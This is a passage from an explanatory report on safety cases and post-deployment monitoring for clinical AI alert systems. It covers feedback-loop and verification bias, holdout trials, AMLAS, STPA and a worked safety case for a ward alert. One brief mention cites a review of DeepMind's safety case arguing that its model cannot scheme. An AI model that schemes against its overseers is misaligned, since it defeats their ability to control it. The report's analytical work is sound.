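Each person who receives an alert needs a clear role, because at Kenwood High School someone who was sent the gun alert only for information could still start a police response. The disabled warnings on Guam are a reason to require anyone who switches off a warning system to arrange a substitute.

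The hospital should also tell staff in writing that they may disagree with the AI, and that if they reject its advice, the hospital will judge that decision by what they knew at the time. This won't bind a court, but it gives staff one less reason to follow the AI just to avoid blame. Mingels and Penders (2026) analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands and found that both groups largely left accountability to institutions. The clinicians, however, reported little legal or organisational support when AI made errors.

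Naming a responsible person is not enough if that person lacks the means to do the job. The EU code requires companies to give the people responsible for managing risk adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A hospital that makes one nurse responsible for every alert, without reducing the nurse's other work, has only decided in advance who will be its liability sink, the person blamed for harm they had little power to prevent.

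## Checking the argument after deployment

A hospital that installs an AI needs to know whether its safety argument still holds a year later. Before release, the developer compared the AI's alerts with what happened to patients. After deployment, the same comparison can make a helpful AI look bad or a harmful one look good, because staff who act on alerts change what happens to patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for checking them after deployment.

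### When a rescued patient counts as a false alarm

Suppose an AI raises 250 alerts for cardiac arrest, and 100 of them are for patients who will have an arrest unless somebody intervenes. The AI's positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of the arrests. The hospital's records now show 60 arrests after 250 alerts, an apparent PPV of 24%, because each rescued patient looks like a false alarm.

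| Arrests prevented after an alert | Apparent PPV | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% |
| 40 | 24% | 71% |
| 70 | 12% | 55% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

The AI is equally accurate in every row. A hospital that trained its staff to respond better would see the figures fall, and might withdraw the AI just as it became most useful. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured PPV was about 65% below its true value.

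They propose a correction that, in effect, adds the prevented events back:

true PPV = apparent PPV + events prevented / number of alerts

The hospital cannot count prevented arrests directly, so it has to estimate them from how many more patients staff treat and how well the treatment works. If staff treat 200 more patients than before, and treatment lowers each one's risk by 20 percentage points, they prevent 40 arrests, and the corrected PPV is 24% + 40/250, or 40%. Any error in the estimated treatment effect makes the corrected PPV wrong too. It should be 32% if the true reduction is 10 points, and 48% if it is 30 points. The correction also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not work for a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

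Ansari and colleagues conclude that one figure, the share of patients without an alert who turn out to be fine, needs no correction. This follows from their assumption that the AI affects care only through its alerts. Reliance on the AI violates that assumption, because staff who are less watchful when there is no alert give those patients different care.

The bias can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. Many hospitals use transfer to intensive care as the event to predict, so an alert that prompts a transfer counts as correct even if the patient didn't need to go.

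### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Some predictions lead doctors to give less care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare those who will not live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy helped most.

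Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive six months. Without it, only 20 of the fast group survive. Under the policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the hospital would see the model's AUC rise from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

Retraining can make this worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant scores 9%, does not get ECMO and dies. When developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts a survival chance of 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the data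 will not show the improvement for these patients, because none of them receive ECMO.

An alert that is exactly as accurate on the ward as it was in testing is probably not preventing the event it predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after deployment, then either the model did not change who got treatment or the treatment made no difference to the people affected. The proof assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that doctors treated everyone alike before deployment.

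### Misses that nobody looks for

Verification bias arises when people are more likely to check a case if the test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

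If cancer is as common among people who had no biopsy as among those who did, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the sensitivity is only 57%. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on 5 missed cancers. The 95% confidence interval for cancers among people with normal scans is 17 to 107, which puts the sensitivity between 38% and 80%. People who have a biopsy despite a normal scan may have had other worrying signs, in which case 57% is too low.

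Sepsis alerts are subject to verification bias because doctors are more likely to order the tests that confirm sepsis after an alert. This bias makes sensitivity look too high, while events the alert helps prevent make it look too low. The two errors can cancel out, so a plausible figure on a dashboard may be accurate only by chance.

### Ways round the problem

A hospital can look for misses by reviewing the records of patients who had no alert. For *Impact of revised criteria set on electronic early‐warning infection alerts*, Michaels, Stanaj and colleagues had clinicians review births with a recorded diagnosis of sepsis to find those where no alert came first. This is efficient, but it finds only the misses that somebody eventually diagnosed. A random sample doesn't have this limitation, but it takes far more work. At setting A on the example ward, 40 of the 8,860 patients without an alert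 deteriorate, so reviewing 300 records would turn up one or two. If half of the misses were among the 900 patients just below the threshold, 300 records from that group would contain about seven. The hospital would still need to review some of the other records to find patients who deteriorated after the AI rated them as very low risk.

A hospital might measure the AI's accuracy only on patients whom staff did not treat, so that treatment does not affect the result. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that these patients are mostly low-risk, and that the mix shifts as clinicians come to trust the AI. They show that the method can still detect a decline in accuracy if the hospital compares patients with similar scores, and if the reasons for treating are either recorded or constant over time. In their simulations,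 too much trust in the model could delay detection. If staff treat 95% of high-scoring patients, for example, the hospital can use only one in 20 of them to check accuracy.

The most direct method is to withhold the alerts from a random group of patients for a while. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024), Chislett, Aslett and colleagues find this easier to defend for SPARRA than for the Epic sepsis model. Scottish family doctors use SPARRA scores to see which patients are at risk of an emergency admission within a year, so the danger is not immediate, and the score is a small part of the doctor's decision. For the sepsis model, they call withholding a "gross violation" of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are already very ill and a missed case can kill. Withholding SPARRA scores only from volunteers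 would not solve the problem, since volunteers are rarely typical of all patients.

Their objection assumes that the alert helps. In the kidney trial, about 3,000 patients had no alerts, and at two of the hospitals these patients were less likely to die than patients with alerts. Chislett and colleagues accept that there may be real uncertainty when a hospital first introduces a model, which makes the first months the best time to withhold alerts. If nobody has shown that an alert helps, that uncertainty arguably continues after the first months.

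In the example ward, a trial large enough to detect the expected benefit would withhold alerts from about 240 deteriorating patients. Without the alerts, attentive staff would catch about 29 fewer of these patients in time, while overloaded staff would catch about 19 more. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to choose the size of such a group by balancing the accuracy of the updated score against the number of people who go without it.

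Some designs avoid withholding alerts from anyone who would otherwise have received them. A hospital that cannot update every ward at once can introduce the new version as a stepped-wedge trial, like the Saudi one. Comparing whole hospitals is easier but gives weaker evidence, because hospitals differ in much besides the software. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) also mentions regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. If the threshold is 4.8%, patients who score 4.7% and 4.9% are nearly identical, but only those who score 4.9% trigger alerts. The comparison needs many patients and doesn't measure the alert's effect on those with very high scores, for whom it may matter most.

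### What to watch, and when to act

Poursoltan and colleagues recommend choosing each measure to inform a particular claim or decision. For the example ward, the hospital might agree on the following before it switches the AI on. The limits are invented.

| Measure | Claim it could disprove | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per nurse per shift | Staff have time to assess every alert | Average above 4 for two weeks | Raise the threshold or add staff |
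| Share of all alerts acted on | Staff respond as they did in the pilot | A quarter below the pilot's figure | Review a sample of dismissed alerts |
| Time from alert to treatment | Treatment starts while it can still help | Over 60 minutes for 1 correct alert in 10 | Change who receives the alerts |
| Dismissals later judged wrong | Staff act on enough correct alerts for the AI to help | 40% of correct alerts | Retrain staff; withdraw the AI at 50% |
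| Misses found by audit | The AI detects 80% of deteriorating patients | Sensitivity below 70% | Lower the threshold or retrain the model |
| Staff performance on test cases without the AI | Staff can cope with an outage | Below their score before installation | Schedule practice without the AI |
| Sensitivity and false-alarm rate by patient group | The AI works for everyone it covers | Sensitivity below 60% in any group | Change that group's threshold or exclude it |

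A hospital can derive some of these limits. If the other rates stay the same as for attentive staff, the AI stops helping when staff dismiss half of the correct alerts, so the hospital should investigate well before that point. The hospital can quickly get the share of all alerts acted on from the log, but this share, like the override rate, mixes good and bad decisions. *Alert to Action* reports that it rose from 8.7% to 12.2% over six months at 14 hospitals of Ochsner Health, while the number of sepsis alerts fell. As with the pharmacists' override rate, the fall in alerts alone could explain the change.

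According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, few studies have checked for differences between patient groups, and those that did found unequal false-positive rates.

It also helps to record whether staff were already treating the patient when the alert appeared. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) suggests checking whether the Epic model's alerts identify patients who are not yet on antibiotics. An AI can score well by picking up traces of a doctor's suspicion, such as an order for a blood test. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that those clues may be missing when the AI is most needed, because nobody has suspected anything yet.

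Limits can also cause false alarms. If the ward sees 10,000 patients a year, setting A produces about 13 correct alerts a month. Staff who dismiss 30% of correct alerts in the long run would exceed the 40% limit by chance in about one month in six. They would almost never exceed it over a full year, but a yearly check would be slow to detect a real problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues use a control chart that adds up small discrepancies across successive patients and signals when the total crosses a limit. This can reveal a slow decline without raising an alarm after every bad week.

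Threshold changes are quick and easy to reverse, but retraining carries a hidden risk. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of vital signs have a 10% risk of deteriorating, and treatment after an alert cuts it to 4%. A model retrained on these patients will rate the pattern at 4%. If the alert threshold is 4.8%, the model will stop raising alerts for patients with this pattern, and their risk will return to 10%. Chislett and colleagues therefore want a group of patients without alerts to retrain on.

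If the hospital withdraws the AI, it can keep the system running without showing its output to staff. This gives a fairly clean measure of the AI's accuracy while the hospital decides what to do next.

### When the software stays the same and the argument fails

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) stresses that a claim in a safety case holds only under assumptions about the setting. For instance, an infrared camera can protect factory workers only if their clothes let enough heat through. Claims about a ward alert likewise depend on assumptions about how it reaches a nurse, which patients are on the ward and how many nurses are on duty.

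An update to other software can break the first of these. Health Canada's *Patient Information Center IX* reports that a patch Philips released in October 2025 for a patient-monitoring system changed which events the system sent to mobile devices, without notifying users. *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait* (2026), an FDA notice, describes an update that could reset all alarm settings to factory defaults, which would erase the thresholds a ward had chosen. FDA (2025) has warned that people with diabetes missed alerts from their devices after changes to their phones.

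Such failures can go unnoticed for years. From July 2022 to July 2024, a Philips service for wearable heart monitors failed to pass some abnormal readings to the technicians who should have reviewed them. According to FDA records, this happened because an analysis step was disabled. The agency received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths related to the problem, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts*. A hospital can guard against such failures by sending a test alert all the way to a nurse's device after every update, and by investigating a sudden drop in alerts as seriously as a rise.

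The patients can change faster than the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may well have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker. But a response procedure designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with a virus, and nurses had less time to respond to any alert during the pandemic.

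A staffing cut can worsen outcomes even if the AI stays just as accurate. Suppose four nurses share 12 alerts on a night shift. If the hospital removes one nurse, the others each get four alerts instead of three. If their response rate fell by 30%, as acceptance did in New York with each additional reminder, they would act on 49% of correct alerts instead of 70%. The ward would then catch about 119 of its 200 deteriorating patients instead of 144. Without the AI, three nurses would probably catch fewer than the original 120, so the AI might still be helping. But the hospital could no longer claim the outcomes in its safety case, and it would need a new estimate of *h* to know whether the AI was worth keeping.

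*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the vendor and the hospital explicitly divide the monitoring when the hospital buys the system, because the vendor knows when the software changes and the hospital knows when staffing changes. A hospital could require the vendor to announce every update in advance, and require its own managers to reopen the safety case before they cut a shift because they are relying on the AI.

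## Putting the safety argument together

A hospital that has measured how its staff respond to alerts still has to combine the results into one argument. Safety engineers have published several methods for this, most of which start from what could harm a patient and work back to what the software and the staff each have to do.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the software

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method with six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the safety argument. If a later test fails, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

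The developers begin with the hazards of the whole system and work out how the machine-learning component could contribute to them. They then make each requirement testable. In one example, a self-driving car that is 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians in their correct positions. For the software, this means the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

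On the example ward, the hazard is a deteriorating patient whom nobody is treating. Suppose the hospital wants staff to catch 140 of the 200 deteriorating patients in time. Staff act on 80% of correct alerts, catch none of the patients whose alerts they dismiss, and catch 40% of those for whom the AI raises no alert. By the formula for *D*, the AI then needs a sensitivity of 75%. If staff act on only half of the correct alerts, no sensitivity is high enough, because they would catch only 100 patients in time even if the AI detected all 200.

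The requirement on the software therefore depends on figures about people. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to consider human oversight and automation bias when they set requirements, but the method covers only the machine-learning component. An AMLAS argument includes an explicit assumption that the requirements are right, and developers have to justify that assumption in the safety case for the whole system.

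For this wider task, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* advises manufacturers to involve clinicians and to look for hazards across the whole clinical pathway before they start on AMLAS, using methods such as structured "what if" questions. It also warns that a model can perform well overall and still be unsafe, because it may miss rare conditions that hardly appear in its data. If a manufacturer says it can install and monitor the software without the hospital's input, the hospital should ask for clear evidence.

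*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for a safety case for software that alerts Welsh ambulance call handlers to possible cardiac arrests. The plan was to analyse the hazards, turn them into requirements on the software and its screen, and then test the system in simulation. There may be too few calls in Welsh to train the software well, so the developers would have to argue separately that it can handle them, however accurate it is in English or Danish.

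### The argument for the whole system

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how the argument about a model fits into a larger one. The larger argument should be balanced (weighing safety against other values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (combining social and technical claims) and grounded in established safety practice. Its top layer is ethical and covers who benefits and who bears the risks. The next layer covers the system in its setting, including staffing and whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. The lowest layer covers the model, using AMLAS if the model has a specific purpose.

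The ethical layer can reveal problems that don't show up in overall results. Suppose the ward AI detected only 35% of young patients who deteriorate, as the Epic sepsis model did for patients under 34 in Massachusetts. Young patients would benefit little from the alerts, which would still draw some of the nurses' attention away from them. The ward could detect more deteriorating patients overall while its young patients became less safe.

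One example in the BIG paper is a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. Its developers identified two hazards, a missed fire and a false alert that sends crews to the wrong place. To limit missed fires, the system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument records, locate them to within 200 metres and report them within three hours of their start. It also must not produce more false alerts than an existing service, which averages 52 a month.

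These requirements cover both kinds of error, but the 95% excludes fires the instrument does not record. The requirements also don't cover what happens after an alert. A fire service that received 52 false alerts a month might respond more slowly to the next real one, so the system layer would need another claim about how crews respond.

### Finding unsafe interactions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find such gaps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each person or device receives. For each action in the diagram, they consider what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or too short. They then look for what could cause those failures.

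*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to a clinician who uses a diagnostic AI. It identifies five hazards: overreliance on the AI, aversion to its advice, unclear or inconsistent explanations, poor communication between clinician and AI, and misunderstanding of the output by the clinician. From these it derives 12 unsafe actions, 22 scenarios that could cause them and six design guidelines.

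The same method works for a ward alert. The table applies it to one action, a nurse's check on a patient after an alert.

| How the check can go wrong | What happens on the ward |
|---|---|
| Nobody does it | The nurse silences the alert without seeing the patient |
| Someone does it wrongly | The nurse trusts a faulty blood pressure reading that triggered the alert |
| It comes too late | The nurse finishes a drug round first, and treatment starts after it could have helped |
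| It stops too soon | The patient looks stable, the nurse dismisses the alert, and nobody looks again as the patient gets worse |

The failure in the last row is easy to overlook because the AI was right and the nurse responded. Neither an accuracy test nor a count of the alerts nurses answered would reveal it.

Hagiwara and colleagues rate AMLAS as "minimal" in how explicitly it models the interaction between people and AI. The rating is fair, but their own STPA analysis leaves out data quality and algorithm failures, so a hospital would need both methods. STPA also does not show how often each failure occurs.

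Among other remedies, Hagiwara and colleagues propose warning the clinician when two methods of explaining the AI's output disagree about which parts of an image mattered. They measure agreement from 0 to 1 and treat 0.4 or less as a sign of risk. But across 40 test images of skin lesions, agreement averaged only 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the warning would appear for almost every image and clinicians would probably learn to ignore it. Their example of a useful warning scored 0.363, far above that average. Another pair of methods, which compare concepts instead of image regions, agreed more often and might give a more selective warning. The researchers have not yet tested the design with clinicians.

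### The AI Clinician as a precedent

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, the experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Because doctors disagree on the best doses, the researchers used expert opinion and published research to define four situations in which a particular decision would probably be dangerous. They then searched 984,269 data points from intensive-care records for these decisions.

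| Unsafe decision | Data points where it was possible | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no drug to raise blood pressure, for a patient with low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| The maximum dose of such a drug, for a patient with high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, for a patient with low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 54% |
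| The maximum dose of fluid, for a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made at least one of these decisions at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total. The original AI Clinician recommended them at 20,079, about 6% fewer. It did better than the clinicians in three of the four situations, but the difference in the third row was not statistically significant.

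The model had originally learned from whether patients survived for 90 days. The researchers then retrained it with an added penalty for each of the unsafe decisions. The retrained model recommended unsafe decisions at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the clinicians made. This is a good example of tracing a hazard to a requirement and then to a change in the software.

The improvement is small in absolute terms, about one data point in 380. The researchers also penalised the same decisions they later counted, and they counted them in the training data. The result shows that the model learned the four rules, but not that it would avoid other dangerous decisions or do as well at another hospital.

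Some of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions may also have been sensible. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, so they may have chosen to wait. The data probably included some dying patients whom doctors had decided not to treat. The researchers did not assess whether patients fared worse after the decisions labelled unsafe.

Most importantly for an advisory system, no clinician used the advice. The study compares what doctors did with what the software would have recommended, but patient outcomes depend on which recommendations doctors follow. If doctors followed the unsafe recommendations and rejected the good ones, patients could be worse off even though the software made fewer unsafe choices than doctors do.

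Some of the same researchers later tested how doctors respond to such advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers invented the AI's recommendations and made a third of them unsafe. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. But they said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

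If doctors responded this way to the retrained AI Clinician, about 19 of every 1,000 recommendations would be unsafe, and doctors would stop 16 of them. They would also stop about 284 of the 981 safe ones. In real work, doctors would probably stop less than 83% of unsafe recommendations, because the unsafe doses in the study were extreme and the doctors were under no time pressure.

An average can also hide the cases where advice is worst. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's recommendations for 6,928 sepsis patients were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time,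 compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Those who received less prescriptive advice did so 42.9% of the time. A safety case that assessed only the recommendations would have underestimated how well these doctors chose. But the comparison does not show that the advice helped, because the study's 31.8% figure is for always following the AI rather than for doctors working without it.

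### A safety case for the ward alert

The top claim for the example ward is that patients are safer with the AI than without it. This claim is too vague to test until the hospital defines its terms. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that DeepMind claimed its model could not cause "severe harm" but did not define the term, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as losses of over $1 billion from a single incident.

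Suppose the hospital wants to use setting B. It specifies the ward, the software version, the staffing and what counts as deterioration. It then defines "safer" as meeting two conditions. Without the AI, staff caught 120 of every 200 deteriorating patients in time, so with it they must catch more than 120. The AI may also raise at most 150 false alerts for each extra patient they catch.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, call this kind of argument comparative. They note that people often compare an AI with an existing system that nobody certified as safe. The ward's staff missed 40% of deteriorating patients without the AI, so improving on that makes the AI worth having but does not make the ward safe.

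The table sets out the rest of the case. The figures and limits are invented, although three of the limits follow from the formula for *D*.

| Sub-claim | Evidence required | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the AI raises an alert for 60% of deteriorating patients | Silent running on this ward, with a review of patients who had no alert | Sensitivity of 50% or less, or much lower in one patient group |
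| **Alert load:** nurses have time to assess every alert | Counts of all alerts, including repeats, and waiting times on the busiest shifts | More than 1 alert in 10 waits over 30 minutes on busy shifts |
| **Human response:** staff act in time on 80% of correct alerts | Blinded review of a sample of alerts, with separate results for nights | Staff act on 73% or less |
| **Wrong advice:** false alerts seldom lead to harmful treatment | Records of what followed each false alert, and test cases with wrong alerts | More than 1 false alert in 20 leads to needless antibiotics or intensive care |
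| **Silence:** staff catch 40% of deteriorating patients who have no alert | Review of misses, compared with similar patients before installation | Staff catch 30% or less |
| **Responsibility:** someone who is able to act receives every alert and is free to disagree with it | Rotas, written policy, unannounced drills and staff interviews | A shift has no named recipient, or staff say they follow alerts to avoid blame |
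| **Monitoring:** the hospital would soon notice if another sub-claim became false | Limits agreed in advance, test alerts after updates, and a named person who can switch the AI off | An audit finds a breach that monitoring missed for over a month |

Each limit (50%, 73% and 30%) is the rate at which the ward would catch only 120 patients if the other two rates were as claimed and staff caught none of the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

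Smaller shortfalls can add up. If sensitivity is 57%, staff act on 76% of correct alerts, and staff catch 35% of patients with no alert, none of the three sub-claims reaches its limit. Yet the ward would catch only about 117 patients, fewer than without the AI. The hospital therefore has to put the measured rates into the formula together, not just check each row separately.

### Why the verdict differs between settings

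Under the earlier assumptions for less vigilant staff, nurses act on 80% of correct alerts at setting B but only 50% at setting A. At both settings, they catch 40% of the patients the AI misses.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 980 | 196 |
| Deteriorating patients whose alerts staff dismiss | 80 | 24 |
| Caught, of 200, if staff catch none of the dismissed patients | 96 | 128 |
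| False alerts per extra catch | No extra catches | 25 |
| Caught, of 200, if staff catch 40% of the dismissed patients | 128 | about 138 |
| False alerts per extra catch | 123 | 11 |

Setting B meets both conditions whatever happens to the dismissed patients. Setting A fails if nobody looks at those patients again, and passes if staff watch them as closely as everyone else. At setting A, staff would have to catch 30% of the dismissed patients to match the ward without the AI, and about 38% to stay within 150 false alerts per extra catch.

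It would be hard to show that they do. If the hospital found that staff had caught 32 of the 80, or 40%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 51%. Even after 10,000 patients, the hospital could not be confident that setting A met its conditions. It would not have shown that setting A was safer, or that it was harmful. The rule suggested earlier, that someone reassesses every dismissed patient, would also improve the evidence because each reassessment leaves a record.

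The case for setting B relies more on staff noticing deterioration themselves, because the AI raises no alert for 80 deteriorating patients, twice as many as at setting A. If staff catch 30% of these patients instead of 40%, and none of the patients whose alerts were dismissed, the benefit disappears. A hospital that chose setting B would therefore undermine its safety argument if it cut routine observations because it had an AI.

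### The risk of confirming what one already believes

A hospital that has paid for an AI will usually want to conclude that it is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this bias. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises her objections: authors look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached, write the case after finishing the system, and treat it as paperwork. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning.

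The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the manufacturers took four years to write it and left 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, without proper mitigation. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

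Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommends renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate the equipment a major role in writing them. On the ward, those people are the nurses who answer the alerts. They are likely to know if, for example, the night shift silences alerts during handover, which a vendor could not learn from test data.

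Leveson prefers rules that prescribe what a developer must do. In *NYTimes*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that a required process avoids confirmation bias because developers do not choose what to show the regulator. This is an advantage, but the rules would have to require more than accuracy, as the kidney alerts showed. A regulator could combine the two approaches by prescribing the evidence, such as the middle column of the safety case table, and letting the hospital base its argument on the results.

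Supporters of safety cases mostly answer the charge of bias with independent review. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* accepts Leveson's point about bias and replies that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each case rigorously. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore system, and so has some stake in defending it. The DeepMind review shows what an outside team can find, but it took six people about four person-months in total. Few hospitals could commission that much work for every alert. Hospitals using the same software could share a review, but each would still need someone independent to check its own staffing and response rates.

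Reviewers also tend to join late, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that authors search throughout the work for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. It also describes counter-cases like those the DeepMind reviewers wrote. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that authors should record the reason for each defeater, the assumptions behind it and how serious it is, especially when they dismiss it. A later reviewer can then check whether they dismissed it too easily.

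A counter-case against setting B might be that the figure of 120 catches without the AI is too low. The hospital may have measured it in a year when the ward was short of nurses, and since hired more. If staff could now catch 130 patients without the AI, catching 128 with it, as in the pessimistic case, would be a loss. The hospital could answer this objection by introducing the AI in a stepped-wedge trial. If it cannot, the objection should stay in the safety case as an unresolved doubt.

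Fixing limits in advance removes another way to favour a preferred answer. At setting A, in the better case, the AI raises 123 false alerts for each extra patient caught. After seeing this result, a committee that already liked the AI could set the limit at 150, and a sceptical one could set it at 100, without either misreporting anything. If the hospital records its limit and its reasons before it sees the data, it can still change the limit later, but it has to explain why.

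There is little empirical evidence that safety cases help. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support them, concede this and also accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. Wilkinson points out that major accidents in the oil industry are too rare for researchers to separate the effect of safety cases from everything else. The effect would be easier to measure in hospitals, because patients deteriorate every day. Researchers could ask some hospitals to write a full safety case before they switch on an alert and others to follow their usual procedure, then compare how many deteriorating patients each group catches in time.
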